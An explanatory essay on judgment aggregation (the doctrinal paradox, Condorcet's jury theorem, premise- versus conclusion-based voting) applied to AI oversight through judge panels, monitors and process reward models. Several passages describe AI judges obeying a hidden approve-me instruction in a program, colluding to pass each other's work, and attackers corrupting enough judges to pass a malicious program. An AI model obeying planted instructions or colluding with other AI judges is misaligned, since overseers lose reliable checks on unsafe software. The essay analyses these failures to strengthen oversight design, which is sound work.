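# Combining Verdicts or Combining Reasoning in AI Oversight

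## Two ways to combine several judgments

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine group members' judgments on connected questions into a single group judgment. Courts, hiring committees and scientific panels all face this problem. Companies and researchers who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) face it too, because they often have several people or AI models check the same work. A verdict is a judge's final output on a case, such as a label, score, preference or alarm, without the reasons for it. An overseer can count the verdicts (verdict aggregation) or pool the steps and reasons behind them and derive the result from those (reasoning aggregation). The two methods can give opposite answers even when every judge is consistent.

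The standard example is a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

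Two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. But a majority also holds that the contract forbade the act, and a majority holds that the defendant did it, which together would make the defendant liable. Each judge has applied the law correctly, but the majority answers in the bottom row are inconsistent with it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986 and examined them at length in *The One and the Many* (1993), under the name "doctrinal paradox". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the same structure to the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit then extended the problem beyond courts, and explained in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that it arises because each premise is supported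 by a different majority. Judges 1 and 2 accept one premise, judges 1 and 3 accept the other, and only judge 1 accepts both.

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) defines two procedures that keep the court from contradicting itself. Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each sub-question and derives the conclusion from the winning answers, so the court finds the defendant liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member works out a conclusion privately and the group votes only on conclusions, taking no position on the premises. The court then finds the defendant not liable.

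Each procedure has a drawback. A group that votes only on conclusions cannot give reasons for its decision, since it has adopted none. A group that votes on premises can overrule its own members, sometimes all of them. List and Pettit imagine three employees who will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the group must make a sacrifice that all three oppose. When any single reason would suffice, a group can also reject something that every member supports. List gives the example of three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific, one for religious and one for economic reasons. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so the habitat goes unprotected.

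List tried to work out how common these cases are. With two premises that must both hold, and every possible combination of individual judgments weighted equally, the share of combinations on which the procedures disagree approaches 25 percent as the group grows. A different weighting gives 12.5 percent. Neither figure estimates what real committees do, but conditions that make disagreement nearly certain are easy to find. If each member of a large group has a 60 percent chance of accepting each premise, independently of everything else, majorities will almost surely accept both premises. But each member has only a 36 percent chance of accepting both, so a majority will almost surely reject the conclusion.

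A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet five conditions together when the questions include premises and a logical compound of them. The procedure must accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, give all members equal weight, settle every question by the same rule applied to the votes on that question, leave no question open, and never produce contradictory judgments. The conclusion-based procedure breaks the fourth condition by leaving the premises open, and the premise-based procedure breaks the third by ignoring the votes on the conclusion.

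Kornhauser and Sager held that neither procedure is always better, and proposed that a court facing the paradox should discuss it and take a "metavote" on which procedure to use. In *The Many as One* (2004), they also drew a distinction that is important for AI, between preferences, over which each person has the final say, and judgments, which are right or wrong by an external standard. Friends choosing a restaurant can count votes without considering the reasons behind them. A person who says which of two AI answers has the nicer tone expresses a preference, while a person who says whether a proof is valid makes a judgment, and a mistake in the reasons for that judgment is a reason to doubt it. For judgments, the choice of procedure also affects how often the group is right and what a member can gain by misreporting.

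### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for counting votes on matters of fact goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem applies to a majority vote between two alternatives, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states its assumptions that all voters have the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

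If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right 92 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy, to 35 percent with three judges and 25 percent with eleven.

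Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy, and secret ballots do not guarantee it. Judges who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Nearly every juror will get this case wrong, and adding jurors will not help. In the extreme case, if three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and are always right or wrong together, their majority is also right 70 percent of the time.

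If we hold all the shared circumstances of a case fixed, the judges' remaining errors are plausibly independent. But the theorem also assumes that judges are better than chance, and that fails in cases where the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann use a weaker assumption, roughly that cases where judges beat chance by a given margin are at least as common as cases where they fall below it by the same margin. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

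For panels of AI judges, researchers express the loss as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would provide the same information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives 2.2 effective votes for a panel of nine, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives 3.5 for a panel of ten.

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) grants that majority voting does well on yes-or-no and short multiple-choice questions, but argues that with a hundred or more possible diagnoses, the votes scatter and may never settle on the right one. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that List and Goodin extended the theorem to longer lists of options, provided each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. But that result describes what happens as the group becomes very large, so the objection still has force for small panels.

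### Language models and the systems that check them

Outside courts, people seldom combine judgments by a formal rule. Slavkovik noted in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) that they prefer to talk until they agree, and that artificial agents could not yet do this. Language models now can, so the choice between counting verdicts and pooling reasons has become a practical one for AI.

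A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that had completed only this first stage of training. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with unrelated facts. Later training turns such a model into an assistant that stops after answering the question.

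A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. An overseer can inspect it as well as the answer, much as a reader can inspect a court's written opinion as well as its ruling.

A reward model learns to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train or select another model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual method. People say which of two outputs they prefer, and the reward model learns to assign scores whose difference predicts their choices. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and if one output scores a point higher, it predicts that people will prefer that output about 73 percent of the time.

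A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that watches what an AI system does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The monitor reviews each session after it ends, reads both the agent's actions and its reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people.

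### Four points at which judgments can be combined

There are more options than the two procedures in the contract case. An overseer can combine judgments at four points, and the same court example can illustrate all four.

A clerk who collects only the final verdicts finds two votes to one for the defendant. This is verdict aggregation, which also includes averaging scores, taking the median and acting on the highest alarm. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) tested several kinds of ballot on groups of language models, including one in which each voter ranks all the answers and one in which each voter spreads up to 25 points among them. These ballots carry more information than a single vote, but they don't include the voters' reasons.

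The court can instead vote on separate steps or criteria and use a rule to derive the result from those votes. This premise-based procedure requires the judges to agree in advance on the steps and how they bear on the conclusion. Contract law supplies these steps, but there may be no agreed steps for judging an essay or a long computer program. List points out that members of a group can disagree about the logical connections as well as the premises.

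The court can instead give all three written opinions to one reader, who decides without being bound by the majority. If judge 2 denied the act only because of a misread date, the reader can set that opinion aside. But no one can outvote the reader if the reader makes a mistake. *Decision Protocols* includes a similar arrangement, in which a new, neutral agent reads the reasoning in everyone's final answers and writes its own answer. All those answers came from one model playing different personas, so the agent probably had less variety to draw on than three human judges would have provided.

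Finally, the judges can write or revise their reasoning together before anyone decides. In the debates that *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares with plain majority voting, agents see each other's responses and revise their own over repeated rounds. How far this pools reasoning depends on what the agents take from each other. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent counts how many of its neighbours gave each answer and updates its beliefs on those counts alone. A debate that worked this way would be a repeated exchange of verdicts. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) sorts the ways debates end into majority votes, decisions by a judge, and consensus, where nobody disagrees with the proposed solution. A single system may well combine judgments both during the debate and at its end.

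The main methods of AI oversight usually fall as follows.

| Method | What the overseer combines | Usual point of combination |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision (judging each step of a model's reasoning) | Scores for the steps of a solution | Separate steps |
| Several reward models | Scores for a whole output | Final verdicts, or separate criteria if each model scores a different quality |
| Human labelers | Labels or preferences | Final verdicts, or one reader if someone studies their written reasons |
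| Panels of AI judges | Votes or scores | Final verdicts |
| Monitors | Alarms or suspicion scores | Final verdicts |
| Debate | Arguments that respond to each other | Reasoning written together, then a vote or a judge |

Process supervision is slightly unusual in this list because a single judge may score all the steps. The overseer still has to combine many small judgments into one, with the same choice of rules. In outcome supervision, the alternative, the judge scores only the final answer.

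### Correlated errors, corruption and collusion

Suppose three AI judges examine a program and all declare it safe to install, but it deletes the user's files. The judges could have reached that verdict in different ways.

Perhaps all three models learned from the same outdated manual, which describes the dangerous command as harmless. Their errors would then be correlated, meaning that the judges make the same mistake because they share data, methods or blind spots, even though each one reports what it actually concluded.

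Perhaps the program's author hid a line in it telling any AI reader to approve, and the judges obeyed. This is corruption, in which a participant reports something other than its sincere judgment because of an attack, an instruction, a bribe or a fault. Corruption may affect one judge or all of them. Three judges who obey the same hidden line are all corrupt, but they have not coordinated.

Perhaps two of the judges had instead settled on passing each other's programs, and the third was careless. Collusion means that two or more participants coordinate their reports toward a result the overseer does not want. Researchers disagree about whether this requires communication. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) follows economists in recognising tacit collusion, where the parties never communicate, and warns that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may break down for AI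 systems that communicate very differently from humans. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) requires communication, explicit or implicit, and classes anything less as coordination or cooperation. The broader definition suits oversight better, since two copies of one model might recognise each other's style and approve each other's work without exchanging a message.

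These problems need different remedies. Keeping the judges apart can stop them from exchanging messages, but it doesn't fix an error in a manual they have all read. Correcting the manual would fix the correlated error, but colluding judges would still pass the program, and so would judges that obey the hidden line.

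## A committee judging a two-part claim

The court in the contract case finds the defendant liable if it votes on premises and not liable if it votes on conclusions. If there is a fact of the matter about the contract and the act, one of these rulings is wrong, and we can ask which procedure errs more often. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) answers this for a simple model of a committee, and *Democracy and Argument* is a short version of the same work. The philosophers' example is a university department that should grant tenure if and only if the candidate is good enough at both teaching and research.

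The committee has an odd number of voters, n, so there are no ties. Each voter is right about each premise with probability p, which is above one half, and each premise is true with probability q. A department with low standards has a high q, because most candidates meet them. The model assumes that voters err independently of one another, that a voter's errors on the two premises are independent, and that the truth of one premise is independent of the truth of the other.

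Maj(x) is the chance that most of the n voters are right when each is right with probability x. It is the sum of C(n, j) xʲ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. For three voters, this is 3x²(1 − x) + x³. As n grows, Maj(x) rises towards 1 if x is above one half and falls towards 0 if x is below, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

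Under the premise-based procedure, the majority is right on each premise with probability M = Maj(p). The result of the conclusion-based procedure depends on how often a single voter's conclusion is right.

| Which premises are true | How often | Premise-based verdict is right | One voter's conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | q² | M² | p² |
| Only one | 2q(1 − q) | 1 − M(1 − M) | 1 − p(1 − p) |
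| Neither | (1 − q)² | 1 − (1 − M)² | 1 − (1 − p)² |

In the middle row, for example, the claim is false, and the premise-based procedure accepts it only if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. To find how often the conclusion-based procedure is right, we apply Maj to each entry in the last column. The overall accuracy of either procedure is the average of its accuracies in the three rows, weighted by how often each row occurs.

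### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

If three voters are each right about a premise 70 percent of the time, and each premise is true half the time, M is 0.784.

| Which premises are true | How often | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one | 50% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 25% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Overall | | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The two procedures reach the correct verdict almost equally often, about 81 percent of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how often a committee is right for the right reasons, meaning that it makes no mistake on the way to the conclusion. For the premise-based procedure, this requires a correct majority on each premise, which has probability M², or 61 percent. For the conclusion-based procedure, it requires a majority of voters who are each right about both premises. Each voter is right about both with probability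 p² = 0.49, so at least two of the three are with probability 49 percent. About a quarter of the premise-based procedure's correct verdicts therefore involve a mistake about a premise, while two fifths of the conclusion-based procedure's correct verdicts lack a majority who were right about both premises.

On this measure the premise-based procedure is never worse, for any n, p and q. If most voters are right about both premises, they form a correct majority on each one. The reverse does not hold, because different voters may make up the two majorities.

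Whether the reasons matter depends on what happens after the verdict. A department that only needs to say yes or no can accept a correct rejection made for the wrong reason. But the mistake does harm if the department also tells a candidate with weak research and good teaching to improve her teaching. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that some philosophers count a belief as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. On that view, a procedure that is reliably right, even for the wrong reasons, has some merit.

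Voters can get lucky in this way only when the claim is false. Suppose the candidate is good at research but not at teaching. A voter with p = 0.7 is right about both with probability 0.49, spots the poor teaching but underrates the research with probability 0.21, and gets both wrong with probability 0.09. In all three cases the voter correctly votes no, so a voter who understands the case only 49 percent of the time votes correctly 79 percent of the time. The conclusion-based procedure benefits more from these lucky votes than the premise-based procedure does, and it benefits most when voters make many mistakes and most claims are false. A small committee also gives the premise-based procedure fewer votes with which to average out mistakes.

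With the same three voters and q = 0.2, the conclusion-based procedure is right 92.8 percent of the time and the premise-based procedure 90.1 percent. With q = 0.8, the premise-based procedure does better, at 69.7 percent against 63.3 percent. Enlarging the committee also favours the premise-based procedure. With eleven voters and q = 0.5, it is right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.1 percent for the conclusion-based procedure.

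Overall accuracy makes the conclusion vote look better than it is here. When q is 0.2, both premises are true only 4 percent of the time, so a rule that rejected every candidate would be right 96 percent of the time and beat both committees. An overseer looking for rare sound claims, or rare dangerous ones, learns more from separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

Under the same independence assumptions, *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) computes how often a committee of eleven accepts a true claim and how often it accepts a claim with one false premise, the kind of false claim it is most likely to accept.

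| Competence on each premise | True claims accepted, premise-based | True claims accepted, conclusion-based | False claims accepted, premise-based | False claims accepted, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8% | 16.6% | 18.6% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 85.0% | 47.3% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The conclusion vote accepts fewer false claims, but with weak voters it also rejects most true ones. Alabert and Farré prove that if the two error rates count equally, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd committee of three or more and every competence above one half. The near tie among three voters above is consistent with this result. With q = 0.5, three quarters of all claims are false, so that comparison gave three times as much weight to false claims as to true ones.

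The stricter conclusion vote is preferable when accepting a false claim is sufficiently worse than rejecting a true one. Suppose true claims and claims with one false premise are equally common. With eleven voters of 60 percent competence, the conclusion vote is preferable once a false acceptance is about 2.6 times as bad as a false rejection. The required ratio rises to about 11 at 75 percent competence and about 64 at 90 percent. Someone deciding whether to run an unknown program on a hospital's computers might well consider a false acceptance 64 times as bad, but someone sorting essays would not.

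Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise, under which the committee accepts the claim if more voters accept both premises than deny the first, and more accept both than deny the second. If three of seven voters accept both premises, two accept only the first and two accept only the second, this rule accepts the claim, although four of the seven would vote against it. With eleven voters of 60 percent competence, and false acceptances weighted three times as heavily as false rejections, the compromise does better than either standard procedure.

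### True claims and long chains of steps

The conclusion vote is weak when both premises are true, the case in the top row of the tables. A voter then supports the claim only if right about both premises, which has probability p². This is below one half whenever p is below the square root of one half, about 0.707. By the jury theorem, adding voters then makes the committee more likely to reject the true claim. At p = 0.7, a single voter accepts a true claim 49 percent of the time, a committee of three 48.5 percent, a committee of eleven 47 percent and a committee of 101 about 42 percent. The same 101 voters would almost never be wrong if they voted on the premises.

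Most claims worth checking have more than two parts. If a claim is true only when k steps all hold, a conclusion voter accepts a true claim with probability pᵏ, and more voters help only if pᵏ is above one half. For this, p must be above about 79 percent for three steps, 87 percent for five and 93 percent for ten. The premise-based procedure accepts a true claim with probability Mᵏ. This also shrinks as steps are added, but M approaches 1 as the committee grows, so enough voters can make up for any number of steps.

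If three judges are each right about a step 90 percent of the time, and an argument has ten correct steps, one judge working alone accepts the argument 35 percent of the time. The three together accept it 28 percent of the time if they vote on the conclusion and 75 percent if they vote on each step. When exactly one of the ten steps is wrong, they accept the argument 0.4 percent of the time if they vote on the conclusion and 2.2 percent if they vote on each step.

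These figures assume that a judge's errors on different steps are independent, but often they aren't. A judge who misreads the definition at the top of a proof will probably misjudge several later lines too. Alabert and Farré adjust the formula by replacing p² with the chance of being right about the first premise times the chance of being right about the second given that the first was judged correctly. If these are 70 and 90 percent, a voter accepts a true claim 63 percent of the time, and adding voters makes the conclusion vote more accurate rather than less. In the extreme case, where each voter is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree. An overseer who has measured only how often judges are right about single steps therefore doesn't know enough to choose between the procedures. Both procedures also require the separate assumption that voters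 are independent of one another.

A premise-based committee also has to decide how finely to divide the claim, and the division can change the verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example, which we can apply to a payment that is proper if a manager or a director approved it and a receipt or an invoice documents it. Judge 1 believes only that the manager approved it and that there is a receipt. Judge 2 believes only that the director approved it and that there is an invoice. Judge 3 believes none of this. If they vote on the four facts separately, each is rejected by two votes to one, so the payment is improper. If they vote on the two requirements, approval and documentation, each passes by two votes to one, so the payment is proper. A conclusion-based committee avoids this problem because its members vote only on whether the payment is proper.

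### Voters who share a goal

So far every voter has reported what it believes. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (2013), the economists de Clippel and Eliaz assume instead that voters all want the group to decide correctly and will report whatever serves that goal. Such voters may have good reason to vote against their own evidence. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are split closely enough for one more to decide it, and a voter can learn something from that split. A voter may also consider one kind of mistake worse than the other.

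Their first result compares equilibria, which are patterns of voting that no single voter could improve on by acting differently. An equilibrium is symmetric if all voters follow the same strategy. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that a premise vote can reproduce any symmetric equilibrium of the vote on outcomes. The proof copies the strategies from the outcome vote. A voter who would have voted yes on the outcome now submits a set of answers to the premises that implies yes, and likewise for no, with everyone using the same two sets. Since the others submit only these two ballots, a voter can still only tip the result toward yes or no, so the old strategy remains the best one. The best equilibrium of the premise vote is therefore at least as good as the best symmetric equilibrium of the outcome vote. But in the copied equilibrium the answers about the premises only encode a yes or no, so nobody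 should read them as the committee's reasons.

Voting on the premises can also be strictly better than voting on the outcome. In one of their examples, three judges must accept a claim if at least two of three facts hold. There is a 40 percent chance that facts 1 and 3 hold and fact 2 does not. In that case, each judge sees both true facts with probability one half, only fact 1 with probability one quarter, and only fact 3 with probability one quarter. In every other case, the judges see exactly what is true. A judge who sees only fact 1 can't tell whether fact 3 is false or the judge missed it. When the judges vote honestly on each fact, they combine their partial observations, and the group errs 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent under the best shared strategy for voting on the outcome.

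In large groups, this advantage generally disappears. De Clippel and Eliaz show that for almost every way in which evidence can depend on the truth, the outcome vote has equilibria whose error rate falls to zero as the group grows. The earlier result about p² assumed sincere voters, but strategic voters can correct for their own strictness. Suppose p is 0.6. When the claim is true, 36 percent of voters will believe both premises. When it is false, at most 24 percent will. Neither figure is a majority, but the difference between them is clear in a large group. If voters who doubt a premise still vote yes 28 percent of the time, the yes vote is about 54 percent for a true claim and at most about 45 percent for a false one, so an ordinary majority vote gives the right answer.

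Present-day AI judges are unlikely to coordinate on such a strategy without help, and the theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, not that voters will find it. An overseer can get the same benefit more directly by accepting the claim once 30 percent of a large panel supports it. But the overseer needs to know roughly how competent the judges are, and a panel of three or five is too small to reliably distinguish 24 percent support from 36 percent.

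### Voters who want a particular result

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, drop the assumption that voters share a goal. Each voter has a fixed opinion and wants the group to adopt it. Dietrich and List call a procedure manipulable if a voter who disagrees with the group's answer to some question can change that answer by misreporting their own opinion.

In the contract case, honest votes on the premises make the defendant liable. Judge 2 accepts only that the contract forbade the act, and so believes the defendant is not liable. Judge 2 can get that result by voting dishonestly that the contract did not forbid the act. That premise then loses by two votes to one, and the court finds the defendant not liable. Judge 3, who accepts only that the defendant did the act, could get the same result by voting against that premise. Under the conclusion-based procedure,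 no judge can gain by lying, because each judge votes only on liability and a dishonest vote can only help the side the judge disagrees with.

A judge who has an opportunity to lie may have no motive to do so. Dietrich and List distinguish outcome-oriented voters, who care only that the group reaches their conclusion, from reason-oriented voters, who care only that it adopts their views on the premises. If judge 2 is reason-oriented, lying about the contract is self-defeating, because it makes the court reject a premise that judge 2 accepts. The premise-based procedure is safe from manipulation by reason-oriented voters.

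If all the voters are outcome-oriented, the two procedures give the same result. Under premise voting, a voter who rejects the conclusion can never do worse by denying every premise, and a voter who accepts it can never do worse by affirming them all. When everyone votes this way, each premise receives the same votes that the conclusion would have received. In the contract case, judges 2 and 3 deny both premises, so each premise loses two to one and the defendant is not liable under either procedure. Outcome-oriented voters have no reason to cast anything but these all-or-nothing ballots. De Clippel and Eliaz use the same ballots in their proof, but the voters there have a common goal and vote this way only if nothing better is available.

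The three voters with p = 0.7 accept a true claim 61 percent of the time if they vote honestly on the premises, but only 49 percent of the time if they become outcome-oriented. Outcome-oriented voting also makes the committee's record of its reasons misleading. This suggests that an overseer who wants AI judges to vote on steps should avoid rewarding them for getting their preferred final verdict. Rewarding them for accuracy on each step gives them less reason to misreport, provided the overseer can check the steps.

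Dietrich and List prove that, for questions connected in this way, a voting rule that accepts every consistent set of opinions, always gives complete and consistent answers, and can accept or reject any proposition not settled by logic alone is immune to manipulation only if it is a dictatorship. The theorem does not cover the conclusion-based procedure, because that procedure leaves the premises undecided. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a similar result for numerical judgments. For a single number, though, the choice of rule affects how easily a judge can manipulate the result. If three judges sincerely score an answer 4, 6 and 8, the average is 6, and the third judge can raise it to about 6.7 by reporting 10. The median stays at 6 whatever score above 6 that judge reports.

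Some computer scientists have hoped that, where manipulation is possible, working out how to do it might be hard. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) shows that deciding whether a voter can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly, and one that did would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems. Computing the result of the vote, by contrast, is easy.

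Endriss and colleagues' proof that manipulation is hard needs only three voters. The difficulty comes from the conclusion, which contains an arbitrarily complicated logical formula, so a manipulator has to find a combination of premises that makes the formula true. A small panel voting on a few steps doesn't have this protection. Two premises allow only four possible ballots, and ten allow 1,024, which a computer can check immediately. When the claim requires every step to hold, a voter who wants it rejected can deny every step without searching. Endriss and colleagues warn against treating worst-case hardness as protection in practice.

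### How many votes an attacker needs

An outside attacker, unlike a manipulative voter, can change several ballots at once. Suppose 25 judges are each right about each premise 80 percent of the time, and their errors exactly match the expected proportions. If both premises are true, 16 judges accept both, four accept only the first, four accept only the second, and one accepts neither. The attacker knows how everyone would vote and can choose which judges to corrupt.

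To block the claim under the conclusion-based procedure, the attacker has to reduce the yes votes from 16 to 12, which takes four judges. Under the premise-based procedure, each premise has 20 supporters, and the attacker has to reduce support for one premise to 12, which takes eight judges.

Suppose the first premise is true and the second is false. Only four judges accept both, so the attacker has to corrupt nine more to pass the claim in a conclusion vote. In a premise vote, the first premise already has a majority, and the second has five supporters and needs eight more. If both premises are false, one judge accepts both, and the attacker has to corrupt 12 judges in a conclusion vote. In a premise vote, eight are still enough, because the attacker can reverse both answers of eight judges who deny both premises.

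| Attack | Judges to corrupt, conclusion-based | Judges to corrupt, premise-based |
|---|---|---|
| Block a sound claim | 4 | 8 |
| Pass a claim with one false premise | 9 | 8 |
| Pass a claim with two false premises | 12 | 8 |

A conclusion vote makes it easy to block a true claim but hard to get a false one accepted. If the claim is that a program is safe to run, a saboteur who wants good programs rejected would prefer a conclusion vote, and an attacker with a malicious program would prefer a premise vote. If only one premise is false, though, the attacker needs to control just one more judge under a conclusion vote than under a premise vote. An attacker who controls 13 of the 25 judges can decide the result under either procedure.

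Longer arguments are easier to block under both procedures. With four independent steps, only about 10 of the 25 judges would accept a sound claim in full, so it fails a conclusion vote even without an attack. It still passes a premise vote, but each additional step gives the attacker another one to target. With ten steps, chance variation will usually leave one step with about 17 supporters instead of 20, and the attacker can block the whole argument by corrupting five judges on that step.

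## Scoring each step or only the answer in mathematical reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes a chain of steps, which supports the answer only if every step is correct. Developers who score these solutions can judge each step and derive a result, or judge only the final answer, which is the same choice the tenure committee faced. Unlike the committee, they usually have a single reward model do all the judging.

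An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution. Developers take problems with known answers, have a language model write many solutions, and label a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one. The reward model learns to predict this label from the text of the solution. A process reward model learns from a label for each step and estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. Step labels cost more because a person or a capable model has to read the steps, whereas a simple program can compare two answers.

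An outcome reward model reads the whole solution, even though its labels depend only on the answer. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the intermediate steps of some solutions with steps from other solutions and kept the final step unchanged. The outcome models then scored the solutions much less accurately, so they had been using the reasoning and not just the final answer.

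Researchers often compare reward models by best-of-N selection. A language model, the generator, writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the researchers check the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The usual baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model. Majority voting is a form of verdict aggregation because it uses only the final answers. It works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, but it cannot find a correct solution that the generator produces only rarely.

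### The first comparisons

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared supervising each step with supervising only the final answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake. Both kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers, but keeping reasoning mistakes low required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best results cut wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and reasoning mistakes among solutions with right answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

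*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more labels. Human labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers mostly saw solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. A smaller experiment suggested that choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

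The researchers tested the reward models on 500 competition problems, with 1,860 solutions to each, and on 234 questions from recent school exams and contests, with 100 solutions to each.

| Method of selection | Competition problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

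These totals make majority voting look worse than it was. It beat the outcome model on all three school exams, including by 80.0 to 68.9 percent in calculus. It lost heavily only on the contest questions, by 32.8 to 49.1 percent, probably because right answers are rarer there. In one example that Lightman and colleagues picked out for display, the process model found a correct solution to a trigonometry problem. The generator solved that problem only about once in a thousand attempts, so a majority vote would almost certainly have missed the answer.

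These results do not isolate the effect of step labels. The outcome model was trained on different solutions, and on about ten times as many. Some of its labels were also wrong, because checking only the answer marks a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process model supplied the labels instead of humans. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: one for each step, one for the whole solution that required every step to be correct, and one for the whole solution based only on the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the single label based on the steps beat the one based on the answer. The advantage of step labels therefore comes partly from catching bad reasoning behind right answers and partly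 from showing where a mistake occurs.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision. In the small experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision became better as the number of step labels grew.

### From step scores to one score

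Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution, so developers have to combine the step scores. Suppose a solution has ten steps, nine scoring 0.95 and one in the middle scoring 0.10. We can compare it with the same solution padded with twenty trivial steps at the end, each scoring 0.99, and with a sound solution whose ten steps all score 0.90.

| Combining rule | Solution with one bad step | Padded version | Sound solution |
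|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.900 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.349 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The mean gives the bad step a tenth of the weight, although one invalid step is enough to invalidate a proof. Padding reduces that weight to a thirtieth, and the flawed solution then scores higher than the sound one. The minimum and the product both rank the sound solution far ahead.

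If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is correct. But the product penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with ten steps gets 0.60, one with 40 gets 0.13, and one with 54 falls just below the flawed ten-step solution. This penalty is fair if the scores are accurate, since a longer chain has more steps that could be wrong. If the reward model gives 0.95 to steps that are correct 999 times in 1,000, the penalty is unfair, because a chain of 54 such steps is correct about 95 percent of the time.

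Using the minimum step score avoids compounding small doubts in this way, but it ignores how many steps are doubtful. A solution whose ten steps all score 0.50 ranks above one with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.40. An unreliable scorer is also more likely to give at least one very low score when a solution is long.

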